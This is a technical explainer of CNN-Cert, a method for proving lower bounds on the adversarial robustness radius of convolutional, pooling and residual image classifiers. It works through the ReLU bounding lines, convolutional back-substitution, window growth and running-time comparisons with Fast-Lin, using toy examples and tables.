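# CNN-Cert: linear robustness bounds for convolutional, pooling and residual networks

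## What CNN-Cert certifies, and the method it extends

CNN-Cert is an algorithm for checking convolutional neural networks, a common kind of image classifier. Given a trained network and an image, it computes a distance and proves that no change to the image within that distance can alter the network's answer. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced it at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and presented it at the AAAI conference in January 2019.

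People want such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network puts them in a different class. One way to test a network is to attack it, but many defences passed that test until somebody designed an attack specifically against them. A proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

### Distances around an image

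A classifier gives an image x₀ one score per class and predicts the class c with the highest score. The perturbation ball of radius ε is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x₀. This distance can be measured with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm, which is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, or the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels.

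The minimum distortion is the size of the smallest change that makes the network predict a class other than c. It usually can't be computed, so in practice we bound it from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound, the attack distance, which is the size of the smallest successful change it found. A verifier such as CNN-Cert gives a lower bound, the certified radius, which is a distance within which it has proved that the prediction stays the same. A certificate may also be targeted, meaning it rules out a switch to one particular class t but not to other classes.

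A certificate covers one image and one trained network. It guarantees only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. It does not cover a rotation or a change of lighting that moves the pixels further than ε.

A small example illustrates the definitions. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons that receive h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂ − x₁. Each neuron applies the ReLU function σ(y) = max(y, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Let the score of class c be σ(h₁) + 1 and the score of class t be σ(h₂). The input (1, 0) then scores 2 for c and 0 for t. The scores tie at (−0.5, 0.5), and no input closer to (1, 0) in the ℓ∞ norm produces a tie, so the minimum distortion is 1.5. An attack that stopped at (−1, 1) would find a distortion of 2. A verifier's lower bound is correct if it is at most 1.5, and it is more useful the closer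 it is to 1.5.

### Why nobody computes the exact distance

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. If we fix which neurons are on (positive input) and which are off, the whole network is one linear function, which is easy to minimise. But n neurons that could be on or off allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and an exact solver may have to work through many of them. Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the exact solver Reluplex, showed in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. Even a small network can take long to verify. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) cite a case with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 hidden neurons on which Reluplex can need a few hours for a single data point.

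Even approximating the minimum distortion is hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 radius within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum distortion, where n is the number of neurons. This is a worst-case result, and fast verifiers may come closer on real networks, but the gap between the certified radius and the true minimum has to be measured for each network.

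### Convolutions in brief

A convolutional layer works on a three-dimensional array with a height, a width and a number of channels (three for a colour image, one for a grey one). A filter is a small block of weights, say 3 by 3, that spans all the channels. The layer places the filter on a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the matching input value, sums the products and adds a bias to get one output number. It then moves the filter by a fixed step, the stride, and repeats. Padding is a border of zeros around the input that lets the filter reach the edges. Each filter produces one channel of output.

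IBM's released code for *CNN-Cert* includes a four-layer network for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network's first layer has five 3-by-3 filters with stride 1 and no padding. Each filter fits in 26 positions across and 26 down, so the layer has 5 × 26 × 26 = 3,380 outputs, which it computes from 45 weights and 5 biases. Dense unrolling, which rewrites the layer as a fully connected one, needs a 784-by-3,380 matrix with about 2.6 million entries, roughly 99% of them zero.

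### Two lines around a ReLU

The sum inside a convolution is linear, so a verifier can handle it easily. The ReLU is harder because it is nonlinear, and the solution is to enclose it between two straight lines.

Suppose that, for every image in the perturbation ball, the input y of some neuron lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on and σ(y) = y exactly. If u ≤ 0 it is always off and σ(y) = 0 exactly. Only when l < 0 < u does the verifier have to approximate. The best line above the ReLU then joins its values at the two ends of the range:

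σ(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l)

Below the ReLU there is a choice, since any line a·y with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do. Fast-Lin, the algorithm of Weng and colleagues, takes the same slope as the upper line:

σ(y) ≥ u/(u − l) · y

The shared slope is convenient because one set of coefficients serves for both the upper and the lower bound on the network's output. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) developed CROWN, the successor to the shared-slope method, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN lets the two slopes differ and picks the lower line separately for each neuron. For a ReLU, the adaptive rule sets the lower line's slope to a = 1 if u > −l and a = 0 otherwise.

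That rule comes from minimizing the area between the ReLU and the line a·y over the range [l, u], which is (a·l² + (1 − a)·u²)/2. This area is linear in a, so its minimum is at a = 0 or a = 1, depending on whether −l or u is larger. For l = −1 and u = 3, the shared slope of 3/4 leaves an area of 1.5, while the adaptive slope of 1 leaves 0.5. The CNN-Cert-Relu version uses Fast-Lin's lines, and the CNN-Cert-Ada version uses the adaptive ones.

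### From the output back to the image

Back-substitution combines these per-neuron lines into a bound on the whole network. It starts from the margin, the score of c minus the score of t, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get a lower bound on the margin, it replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs. Those inputs are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the method multiplies through, collects the weights and repeats the replacement. After the first layer, the bound depends only on the image x and has the form A·x + B, where A has one coefficient per pixel and B is a constant.

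The smallest value of such a function over the perturbation ball has a closed formula:

A·x₀ + B − ε‖A‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The minimum of the linear lower bound over the ε-ball is its value at the image minus ε times the dual norm of its coefficients. The maximum of the linear upper bound is computed the same way, with its own coefficients and a plus sign. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients for an ℓ∞ ball, their Euclidean length for an ℓ2 ball, and the largest absolute coefficient for an ℓ1 ball.

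In the toy network with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, h₁ ranges over [−1, 3] and h₂ over [−3, 1]. The margin is σ(h₁) + 1 − σ(h₂). With Fast-Lin's lines, it is at least 3/4·h₁ + 1 − 1/4·(h₂ + 3), which simplifies to x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25. This equals 1.25 at the image (1, 0), and the coefficients sum to 1.5, so the lower bound over the ball is 1.25 − 1.5 = −0.25. The proof fails at this radius because the lines are too loose, even though no adversarial example exists below radius 1.5.

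### Intermediate bounds and bisection

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier needs these intermediate bounds before it can bound the output. It computes them by the same method. For the first hidden layer, the closing formula applies directly. For each later layer, the verifier treats the neurons' inputs as the outputs of a shorter network and back-substitutes from there to the image. It has to work from the first layer onward, because each layer's bounds depend on the lines of all earlier layers. Loose bounds in early layers give loose lines, which make the bounds in later layers looser still.

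This is also why the final bound is not linear in ε, although the closing formula looks linear. A larger ball widens every [l, u], which changes the slopes and therefore A and B. In the toy network, the lower bound on the margin is 2 − 2ε for ε ≤ 0.5, because h₁ is never negative and h₂ is never positive in that range. For larger ε, the Fast-Lin bound is 1.5 − 2ε + 1/(4ε).

There is therefore no equation to solve for the radius, so CNN-Cert searches for it numerically. It picks an ε and computes all the bounds. If the margin is provably positive, it tries a larger ε, and if not, a smaller one. IBM documents 15 steps of this bisection in the released code. Fifteen halvings shrink an interval by a factor of 32,768, so the search itself loses very little precision. The result is valid even if the bound doesn't behave smoothly, because each ε that passes the check is proved independently.

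For the toy network, the search ends at a radius near 0.890 with the shared slope. With the adaptive lower line it ends at 0.833, which is worse, even though that line fits the ReLU more closely. Reducing the area per neuron is a sensible heuristic, but it doesn't guarantee a larger final radius. It usually seems to help on real networks, where Zhang and colleagues report certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

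The certified radius also depends on how the verifier compares the two scores. As Boopathy and colleagues describe the check, the verifier computes a lower bound on the score of c and an upper bound on the score of t, then tests whether the first exceeds the second. In the toy network, this certifies a radius of only 0.774 because the two bounds assume different worst cases. The score of c is lowest when x₂ is low and the score of t is highest when x₂ is high, but no single image has both. The calculations above bound the difference between the scores directly, so the opposing effects of x₂ partly cancel. This takes one subtraction of weights in the last layer and, with shared-slope lines and the same intermediate bounds, never gives a smaller radius than comparing separate bounds.

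### What verifiers could do in 2018

Fast-Lin was built for fully connected ReLU networks. On small networks, Weng and colleagues found that its certified radii were two to three times smaller than the exact values from Reluplex, but that it ran more than 10,000 times faster. It could also handle MNIST and CIFAR networks (CIFAR is a collection of small colour photographs) of up to 7 layers and more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core, far beyond the 300 or so neurons Reluplex had handled.

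CROWN uses the same back-substitution as Fast-Lin but lets the two bounding lines have different slopes, so they can enclose curved activation functions such as tanh, sigmoid and arctan. Zhang and colleagues report that it takes about a minute on one core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. Both methods were formulated for fully connected layers.

Dual-LP is based on linear programming. Fast-Lin and CROWN use a single lower line for each neuron, but a linear program can impose both σ(y) ≥ 0 and σ(y) ≥ y, together with the upper line, and minimise the margin under all of these constraints. Every such program has a dual, a companion problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid lower bound. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong built a verifier on this idea, and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues designed one that can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. Boopathy and colleagues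 use the name Dual-LP for solving the dual of Kolter and Wong's program, which they describe as the best result that Dvijotham's method can reach. However, Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lin and a companion algorithm ran 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods based on linear programming, with radii within 35% of theirs and usually within about 10%.

These methods did not suit convolutional networks very well. Running Fast-Lin or CROWN on one meant unrolling every convolution into a dense matrix with many zeros and carrying those zeros through every back-substitution. Neither method handled max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, or residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Boopathy and colleagues compare eight earlier approaches and credit none of them with exploiting convolutional structure. By their account, only Dvijotham's approach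 combined non-trivial bounds with support for pooling, and its code was not yet public.

CNN-Cert keeps CROWN's lines, back-substitution and bisection. It differs in keeping the intermediate results as convolutions all the way back to the image, and it adds rules for pooling, batch normalization and residual blocks. Boopathy and colleagues report that CNN-Cert returns the same certificate as CROWN when both use the same lines. In that case, any gain over CROWN on a plain convolutional network must be in speed, and it depends on how a bound passes back through a convolution.

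## A convolution after an activation

In a plain convolutional network, every layer after the first applies the activation function to the numbers it receives and then convolves the results with its filters. Boopathy and colleagues treat this pair of operations as one block. If Φʳ⁻¹ is the array of numbers that enter the activation and Φʳ is the array that leaves the convolution, then

Φʳ = Wʳ ∗ σ(Φʳ⁻¹) + bʳ

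where Wʳ holds the filters, bʳ holds the biases and ∗ means convolution. People usually describe a layer the other way round, as a convolution followed by an activation. Putting the activation first suits the verifier, because the lines around an activation depend on the limits l and u of its input, and the entries of Φʳ⁻¹ are exactly those inputs. The network's first layer convolves the image directly. No activation comes before it, so the verifier needs no lines there and loses no precision.

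### The bound for one output

Boopathy and colleagues write each line as a slope times a shifted input:

α_L · (y + β_L) ≤ σ(y) ≤ α_U · (y + β_U)

For a ReLU that can be on or off, α_U = u/(u − l) and β_U = −l, and Fast-Lin's lower line has β_L = 0. The rest of the derivation uses only each neuron's two slopes and two shifts, so it applies to any activation that the verifier can bound above and below with lines.

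Take one entry of the output, at position n in channel z. A position is a row and a column. The weight at offset i inside the filter multiplies the value at position n + i, so the convolution is a sum over all offsets i and all input channels k:

Φʳ(n, z) = Σ Wʳ(z; i, k) · σ(Φʳ⁻¹(n + i, k)) + bʳ(z)

To bound this sum from above, the verifier uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative, as in any back-substitution. Let W⁺ be a copy of the filter that keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and let W⁻ do the same for the negative weights. The coefficient of Φʳ⁻¹(n + i, k) in the upper bound is then

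A_U(n, z; i, k) = W⁺(z; i, k) · α_U(n + i, k) + W⁻(z; i, k) · α_L(n + i, k)

Only one of the two terms is ever nonzero, since a weight can't be both positive and negative. Everything that doesn't multiply an entry of Φʳ⁻¹ goes into a constant:

B_U(n, z) = Σ [W⁺ · α_U · β_U + W⁻ · α_L · β_L] + bʳ(z)

The slopes and shifts in this sum are again those of the neuron at (n + i, k). The lower bound has the same form with U and L swapped. The two bounds enclose the whole block between two linear functions of its input.

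The paper's appendix includes the bias bʳ(z) in the derivation but omits it from the definition of B. The summary table in the main text correctly includes it. An implementation that omits the bias shifts both bounds by bʳ(z), and one of them can then be false.

Fast-Lin uses the same slope for a neuron's upper and lower bounds, so each entry of A is a weight times the slope of the neuron whose output it multiplies, and the weights' signs affect only the constant B.

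### A one-dimensional example

A signal with three inputs is enough to show the whole calculation. The inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are centred at (0.5, 0, 0), and each can change by up to 0.5, so x₁ lies in [0, 1], and x₂ and x₃ lie in [−0.5, 0.5].

The first filter is (1, −1). At its two positions it gives h₁ = x₁ − x₂, which ranges over [−0.5, 1.5], and h₂ = x₂ − x₃, which ranges over [−1, 1]. Both neurons can be on or off, so both need bounding lines. The second filter is (1, 1) and gives the output σ(h₁) + σ(h₂).

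The upper line for h₁ has slope 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the one for h₂ has slope 1/2 = 0.5. The two equal weights of the filter therefore become 0.75 and 0.5:

σ(h₁) + σ(h₂) ≤ 0.75 · (h₁ + 0.5) + 0.5 · (h₂ + 1) = 0.75h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.875

Substituting x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃ gives a bound in terms of the inputs:

σ(h₁) + σ(h₂) ≤ 0.75x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 0.5x₃ + 0.875

At the centre this equals 1.25. The absolute coefficients sum to 1.5, so moving each input by 0.5 can add at most 0.75, and the output is at most 2.0.

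The true maximum is 1.5. If both neurons are on, the output is x₁ − x₃, which can't exceed 1.5, and neither neuron can exceed 1.5 alone. Interval arithmetic, which passes only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron to the next layer, gives 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. This is too high because it adds the neurons' separate maxima, which require different values of x₂ (−0.5 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂). In the linear bound, x₂ has coefficient −0.75 from one neuron and +0.5 from the other, so most of its effect cancels.

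The linear bound reaches 2.0 at the input (1, −0.5, −0.5), where h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0. The upper line for h₁ is exact there because it touches the ReLU at both ends of the range. The remaining error of 0.5 comes entirely from the line for h₂, which gives 0.5 where the ReLU gives 0.

A linear bound isn't always better than interval arithmetic, though. The table below also includes the lower bounds and a second filter, (1, −1), which requires the sign rule.

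| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | Fast-Lin's lines | Adaptive lines | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of σ(h₁) + σ(h₂) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Minimum of σ(h₁) + σ(h₂) | 0 | −0.375 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Maximum of σ(h₁) − σ(h₂) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimum of σ(h₁) − σ(h₂) | −1 | −1.375 | −1.5 | −1 |

In the third row, σ(h₂) has a negative weight, so the bound uses its lower line. Fast-Lin's lower line has slope 0.5 and drops to −0.5 at h₂ = −1, although a ReLU is never negative. The adaptive rule sets the slope to 0 for this neuron, which makes the bound exact. In the second row, the adaptive rule gives a worse bound than Fast-Lin's because its lower line for h₁ has slope 1 and falls below zero.

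Interval arithmetic does well here because the network has only one hidden layer. In deeper networks it discards the relations between neurons again at each layer. A verifier can use both methods and keep the tighter bound. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes a form of back-substitution that computes a candidate bound at every layer on the way to the image, using the limits already proved for that layer, and keeps the tightest one. For the first output in the table, this would give the range [0, 2.0]. The formulas of Boopathy and colleagues use only the bound at the image.

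### Passing back through the previous filter

In the example, the substitution of x₁ − x₂ for h₁ took one line of algebra. The general version is what makes the method work for deep networks. The verifier has a bound on Φʳ in terms of Φʳ⁻¹, and Φʳ⁻¹ is itself the output of a convolution:

Φʳ⁻¹ = Wʳ⁻¹ ∗ σ(Φʳ⁻²) + bʳ⁻¹

Since this is an equation, the verifier can insert it without any loss. An entry of Φʳ⁻¹ at offset i from position n depends on entries of σ(Φʳ⁻²) at offsets i + j, where j runs over the earlier filter. Several pairs of i and j lead to the same total offset t, and the verifier adds up their contributions:

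A′(n, z; t, m) = Σ A(n, z; i, k) · Wʳ⁻¹(k; j, m), summed over all k and all i + j = t

Here m is a channel of the earlier layer. The biases of that layer join the constant, each multiplied by its coefficient in A. Boopathy and colleagues write the result compactly as A ∗ Wʳ⁻¹. The upper bound on Φʳ is now

Φʳ(n, z) ≤ Σ A′(n, z; t, m) · σ(Φʳ⁻²(n + t, m)) + constant

This has the same form as the sum at the start of the derivation, with A′ in place of the filter. The verifier can therefore bound the activations of Φʳ⁻² above and below with lines, choose between the lines by the sign of A′, compose with the next filter, and repeat these steps until it reaches the image.

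The order of these operations affects how tight the bound is. The verifier adds up all contributions to an entry before it checks the sign. If it chose a line for each contribution separately, it could use both the upper and lower lines for the same neuron in the same bound, and would lose the cancellation that helped with x₂.

The choice between upper and lower lines depends on the signs in A′, not the signs in any filter. In the example, the slopes 0.75 and 0.5 gave x₂ a coefficient of −0.25. Swapping the slopes would make it +0.25. If x₂ were the output of a ReLU in a deeper network, the verifier would use that ReLU's lower line when the coefficient is −0.25 and its upper line when it is +0.25, even though the filters are the same.

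*The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Achour, Kohn and Rauhut, 2025) studies networks that consist only of convolutions, with no activations. Such a network is a single convolution, and its filter comes from multiplying polynomials. The filter (1, −1) stands for a − b and the filter (1, 1) stands for a + b. Their product is a² − b², which stands for the filter (1, 0, −1), so the example network would compute x₁ − x₃ without its ReLUs. The step from A to A′ is the same multiplication, except that the first factor is a block of coefficients belonging to one output neuron.

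### Stride and padding

So far the convolution has had stride 1 and no padding. With stride s and padding p, the weight at offset i multiplies the value at position s·n + i − p instead of n + i. Boopathy and colleagues list the formulas for this case separately, but they differ only in where the verifier looks up each neuron's slopes and shifts.

Composition takes slightly more care. Let the earlier layer have stride s₁ and padding p₁, and let the later one have stride s₂ and padding p₂. Inserting one position formula into the other gives

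s₁·(s₂·n + i − p₂) + j − p₁ = s₁s₂·n + (s₁·i + j) − (s₁·p₂ + p₁)

The composed block therefore behaves like one layer with stride s₁s₂ and padding s₁p₂ + p₁. The combined offset is s₁·i + j, so the earlier stride spaces the later coefficients s₁ places apart before the earlier filter combines them. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2021) gives the corresponding rule for polynomials, in which the later filter's variables are raised to the power s₁.

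If the first filter of the example moves two places at a time over four inputs, it gives h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₃ − x₄. The product is now (a − b)(a² + b²) = a³ − a²b + ab² − b³, and the composed filter without ReLUs is (1, −1, 1, −1). The two neurons no longer share an input, so nothing cancels, and the linear bound is no longer tighter than interval arithmetic.

Padding in a hidden layer is easy to mishandle because the border values are constant zeros that the network inserts after the activation, not outputs of a filter. The verifier has to set their coefficients to zero before it composes with the earlier filter.

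Suppose the example network adds a zero in front of σ(h₁). The second filter then has an extra output, 0 + σ(h₁), at the left edge. Its coefficients on the hidden layer are 0 for the added zero and 0.75 for h₁. If the verifier kept a nonzero coefficient for the added zero, composition would treat that zero as the output of a neuron further to the left, which would depend on x₁. The network has no such neuron, so the resulting bound could be false.

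An attacker can't change the zeros padded around the image, so their coefficients shouldn't count in the dual norm. Counting them would give a smaller certified radius, but it would still be valid.

### How the window grows

An output neuron of a 3-by-3 convolution depends on a patch 3 pixels wide in the layer before. Each value in that patch depends on another 3-by-3 patch one layer further back, and because these patches overlap, together they are 5 wide. After a third filter the window is 7 wide. Müller and colleagues give the general rule, which starts from a single neuron with w = 1:

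new w = (w − 1) · s + f

Here f is the filter width and s is the stride of the layer through which the bound passes. With 3-by-3 filters and stride 1, the widths are 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and each further layer adds two. With stride 2 throughout, they are 3, 7 and 15. The first width is 3 in both cases because a single neuron depends on a single patch, whatever the stride. Achour and colleagues give an equivalent formula, starting from the image, for the filter width of a purely linear network.

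The window is narrow only in height and width. Each filter spans all channels of its input, so the window does too.

The four-layer MNIST network from IBM's code illustrates the effect on the size of A. It has three convolutional layers with five 3-by-3 filters each, followed by a fully connected layer. Boopathy and colleagues list 3,380, 2,880 and 2,420 neurons for the convolutional layers. To bound the 2,420 neurons of the third layer, the verifier goes back through the first two.

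| The bound is a function of | Window | Coefficients per neuron | Coefficients in total | Entries of a dense matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second-layer neurons | 3 × 3 × 5 | 45 | 108,900 | 6,969,600 |
| first-layer neurons | 5 × 5 × 5 | 125 | 302,500 | 8,179,600 |
| pixels | 7 × 7 × 1 | 49 | 118,580 | 1,897,280 |

In the first row, the window holds 1/64 as many numbers as the dense matrix. The fraction rises to 1/27 in the second row and 1/16 in the third because the window grows with depth while the layers do not. In the eight-layer MNIST networks that Boopathy and colleagues tested, neurons in the last convolutional layer have windows 15 pixels wide, which cover more than a quarter of the image. In a network that pads every layer to keep it 28 pixels wide, the window would be wider than the image after 14 layers of 3-by-3 filters.

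Tracking a window saves nothing for the final class scores, because a fully connected layer is a convolution whose filter covers its entire input. The window of each score starts at the full 22-by-22 size of the third layer and grows on the way back to widths of 24, 26 and finally 28 pixels, which is the whole image. Small windows do help with the intermediate bounds, which are needed for each of the thousands of neurons in the hidden layers, while a digit classifier has only ten scores.

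Because the window is small, a neuron in the second layer also depends on only 25 pixels, and the dual norm in its closing formula runs over 25 coefficients. In an ℓ∞ ball, each pixel has its own allowance, so two neurons with separate windows can both reach their limits in the same image. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball instead limits the total change to the image, but the verifier computes each neuron's range as if the entire change fell inside that neuron's window. Each range is correct on its own, but no image in the ball can bring all the neurons to their limits together, and the lines that bound the activation don't reflect this.

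### What remains of weight sharing

A convolutional layer takes little memory to store because it uses the same filter at every position. The bound's coefficients vary by position, despite the convolution notation A ∗ Φʳ⁻¹, because they contain the slopes of individual neurons, which differ.

A fourth input makes this visible in the example. Let x₄ also be centred at 0 with radius 0.5, and return to stride 1. The first filter then gives a third neuron, h₃ = x₃ − x₄, which ranges over [−1, 1] and has slope 0.5. The second filter gives a second output, σ(h₂) + σ(h₃). The two outputs have these coefficients in their upper bounds:

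| | On the hidden neurons | On the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The filters themselves, at both positions | 1, 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Bound on σ(h₁) + σ(h₂) | 0.75, 0.5 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.5 |
| Bound on σ(h₂) + σ(h₃) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |

The same filter (1, 1) gives different coefficients at its two positions. At the second position, both neurons have slope 0.5, so the composed coefficients are half of (1, 0, −1). At the first position, the slopes differ, so x₂ cancels only partly.

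Looser lines are only one reason for this. Even when the radius is so small that every neuron is definitely on or off, the slopes are ones and zeros in a pattern that depends on the image. The weights stay fully shared only if all the neurons have the same slope, as in the purely linear networks of Achour and colleagues. Even a linear network needs different coefficients at the edges if its hidden layers have padding.

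The five filters in the second layer of the MNIST network contain 225 weights in total. The layer's coefficient tensor has 129,600 entries, one rescaled copy of those weights for each of the 24 × 24 positions. Such a layer, with small windows but separate weights at every position, is called locally connected.

The convolution still helps in two ways. First, the windows have a fixed size, and stride and padding determine their positions, so the verifier can store each neuron's coefficients in a small dense block without listing their positions. Second, when the verifier composes A with the filter Wʳ⁻¹, it multiplies every output neuron's coefficients by the same few weights, even though the coefficients differ between neurons. Müller and colleagues describe this step as "a separate transpose convolution" for each neuron, and their GPU version relies on both properties.

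The alternative is dense unrolling, which TorchLean uses in its module *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Operators.Conv*. TorchLean is a library in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One function in the module builds the explicit matrix of a convolution, so composing two layers becomes ordinary matrix multiplication, which is probably easier to reason about in a proof. For the second layer of the MNIST network, that matrix would have about 9.7 million entries.

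CNN-Cert gives the same bound because it leaves out only the zeros of this matrix, which add nothing to the sums. The published results agree. On the four-layer MNIST network, Boopathy and colleagues report an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0406 for both CNN-Cert-Relu and Fast-Lin on the converted network, and ℓ2 radii of 0.1454 and 0.1453, respectively. In the notes to their code, they attribute such small differences to the implementations, since Fast-Lin may stop its bisection after fewer than 15 steps.

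## Running time against dense and sparse matrices

On a plain convolutional ReLU network, CNN-Cert-Relu improves on Fast-Lin only in speed, and how much time it can save depends on how many zeros the dense matrices contain. These are the sizes for the four-layer MNIST network with five filters per layer:

| Layer | Dense matrix | Entries | Entries that can be nonzero | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
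| 1 | 3,380 × 784 | 2,649,920 | 30,420 | 45 |
| 2 | 2,880 × 3,380 | 9,734,400 | 129,600 | 225 |
| 3 | 2,420 × 2,880 | 6,969,600 | 108,900 | 225 |
| 4 (fully connected) | 10 × 2,420 | 24,200 | 24,200 | 24,200 |

At four bytes per entry, the second layer's matrix takes up about 39 megabytes, while the layer's 225 filter weights take up 900 bytes. Across the matrices of all four layers, 293,120 entries can be nonzero. A forward pass (one ordinary run of the network on one image) uses each of these entries once, so it takes 293,120 multiplications.

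### Counting multiplications

Weng and colleagues write one step of Fast-Lin's back-substitution as a matrix product:

A⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾ · W⁽ᵏ⁾ · D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

Here W⁽ᵏ⁾ is the weight matrix of layer k, and D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ has the slopes of the ReLU lines on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Applying the slopes takes one multiplication per coefficient, so nearly all the computation is in the product A · W. Multiplying an a-by-b matrix by a b-by-c matrix takes a·b·c multiplications.

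To bound the 2,420 neurons of the third layer, the dense method first multiplies a 2,420-by-2,880 matrix by the second layer's 2,880-by-3,380 matrix, which takes 23.6 billion multiplications. It then multiplies the result by the first layer's matrix, which takes another 6.4 billion.

With windows, each of the 2,420 neurons starts with 45 coefficients. Multiplying each coefficient by the 45 weights of one filter takes 2,025 multiplications per neuron, or 4.9 million in total. The window then holds 125 coefficients, and each is multiplied by only 9 weights because the image has a single channel, so this second step takes 2.7 million multiplications.

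The same count for the whole network, for a single ε and shared-slope lines, gives:

| Neurons to bound | Dense matrices | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer | 7.6 billion | 1.2 million |
| Third layer | 30.0 billion | 7.6 million |
| Ten class scores | 0.2 billion | 2.7 million |
| Total | 37.8 billion | 11.5 million |

The first layer needs no matrix product. Using windows reduces the total by a factor of about 3,300. Adaptive lines double the figures in both columns because they need two sets of coefficients.

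### The published formulas

Boopathy and colleagues give general running-time formulas for a network with m layers, n filters of size k by k in each layer, an r-by-r input and stride 1. CNN-Cert takes O(r²m⁶k⁴n³) time, and bounding the equivalent dense network takes O(r⁶m²n³). The paper doesn't derive these formulas, but the dense one is easy to reconstruct. Each layer has about r²n neurons, so one matrix product takes about (r²n)³ = r⁶n³ multiplications. Bounding every layer takes about m²/2 products, and O-notation drops the constant factor of 1/2.

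For CNN-Cert, a direct count gives a smaller power of m:

1. After t layers of back-substitution, a window is at most t·k wide and holds at most t²k²n coefficients.
2. Each coefficient meets k²n filter weights, so the next step costs at most t²k⁴n² multiplications per neuron.
3. A neuron in layer j needs these steps for every t up to about j. The squares t² add up to about j³/3.
4. Adding j³/3 over all m layers gives about m⁴/12, and each layer has up to r²n neurons.

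The total is at most about r²n · k⁴n² · m⁴/12, which is O(r²m⁴k⁴n³). The paper's m⁶ is therefore a correct but loose upper bound. Counting the operations in each of the roughly m² steps as if the filter were also m·k wide would give m⁶, but the filter stays k wide throughout.

The measured times fit m⁴ better than m⁶. In the ℓ2 norm, CNN-Cert took 0.88 seconds per image on the four-layer network and 14.14 seconds on the eight-layer network with the same number of filters. Doubling the depth increased the time by a factor of about 16, consistent with m⁴ scaling, whereas m⁶ scaling would give a factor of 64.

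The looser exponent also makes convolution appear to lose its speed advantage beyond a certain depth. Dividing the paper's two formulas gives a speedup of (r/(m·k))⁴ over the dense method, so convolution is faster as long as the depth m times the filter width k is less than the image width r. For 3-by-3 filters on MNIST, this holds for up to nine layers, and all the plain networks in the paper meet the condition. By the direct count, convolution needs fewer multiplications at any depth, because each coefficient is multiplied by k²n weights instead of r²n, even after a window has grown to cover a whole layer.

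### Measured times against dense matrices

Boopathy and colleagues wrote CNN-Cert in Python with numpy, an array library, and numba, which compiles Python loops to machine code. They ran all methods on an AMD Zen server CPU and averaged the results over 10 random test images, each with a random target class. They also wrote a second version of Fast-Lin that uses sparse matrices, which store only nonzero entries. The table gives the ℓ2 results on MNIST for CNN-Cert-Ada. A dash means they list no dense time.

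| Layers | Filters per layer | CNN-Cert, seconds per image | Speed-up over dense Fast-Lin | Speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.06 | 11.7 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.25 | 15.8 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.88 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.25 | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.68 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 8.24 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 14.14 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 17.19 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 10 | 61.72 | – | 1.0 |
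| 8 | 20 | 422.78 | – | 0.6 |

The largest gain over dense Fast-Lin is a factor of 17.2, on the three-layer network in the ℓ1 norm (0.26 against 4.43 seconds). The gain on that network is almost 16 in the other two norms, so this result looks reliable. The gain doesn't seem to depend on the number of filters. It is 10.5 on the four-layer network with either 5 or 20 filters, as expected from the two formulas, which both contain n³.

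Still, a factor of 10.5 is a long way from 3,300. The likely reason is that numpy passes dense products to a highly tuned library routine, which does far more multiplications per second than compiled loops over small windows. The counts do predict how each method slows down with depth:

| | 4 layers | 8 layers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications with windows | 11.5 million | 194 million | 17-fold |
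| CNN-Cert time | 0.88 s | 14.14 s | 16-fold |
| Multiplications with dense matrices | 37.8 billion | 180 billion | 4.8-fold |
| Dense Fast-Lin time | 9.19 s | 47.44 s | 5.2-fold |

So the multiplication counts correctly predict how the gain changes with depth, but they are a poor estimate of its size. The comparison may slightly understate the gain per bound because Fast-Lin may run fewer bisection steps.

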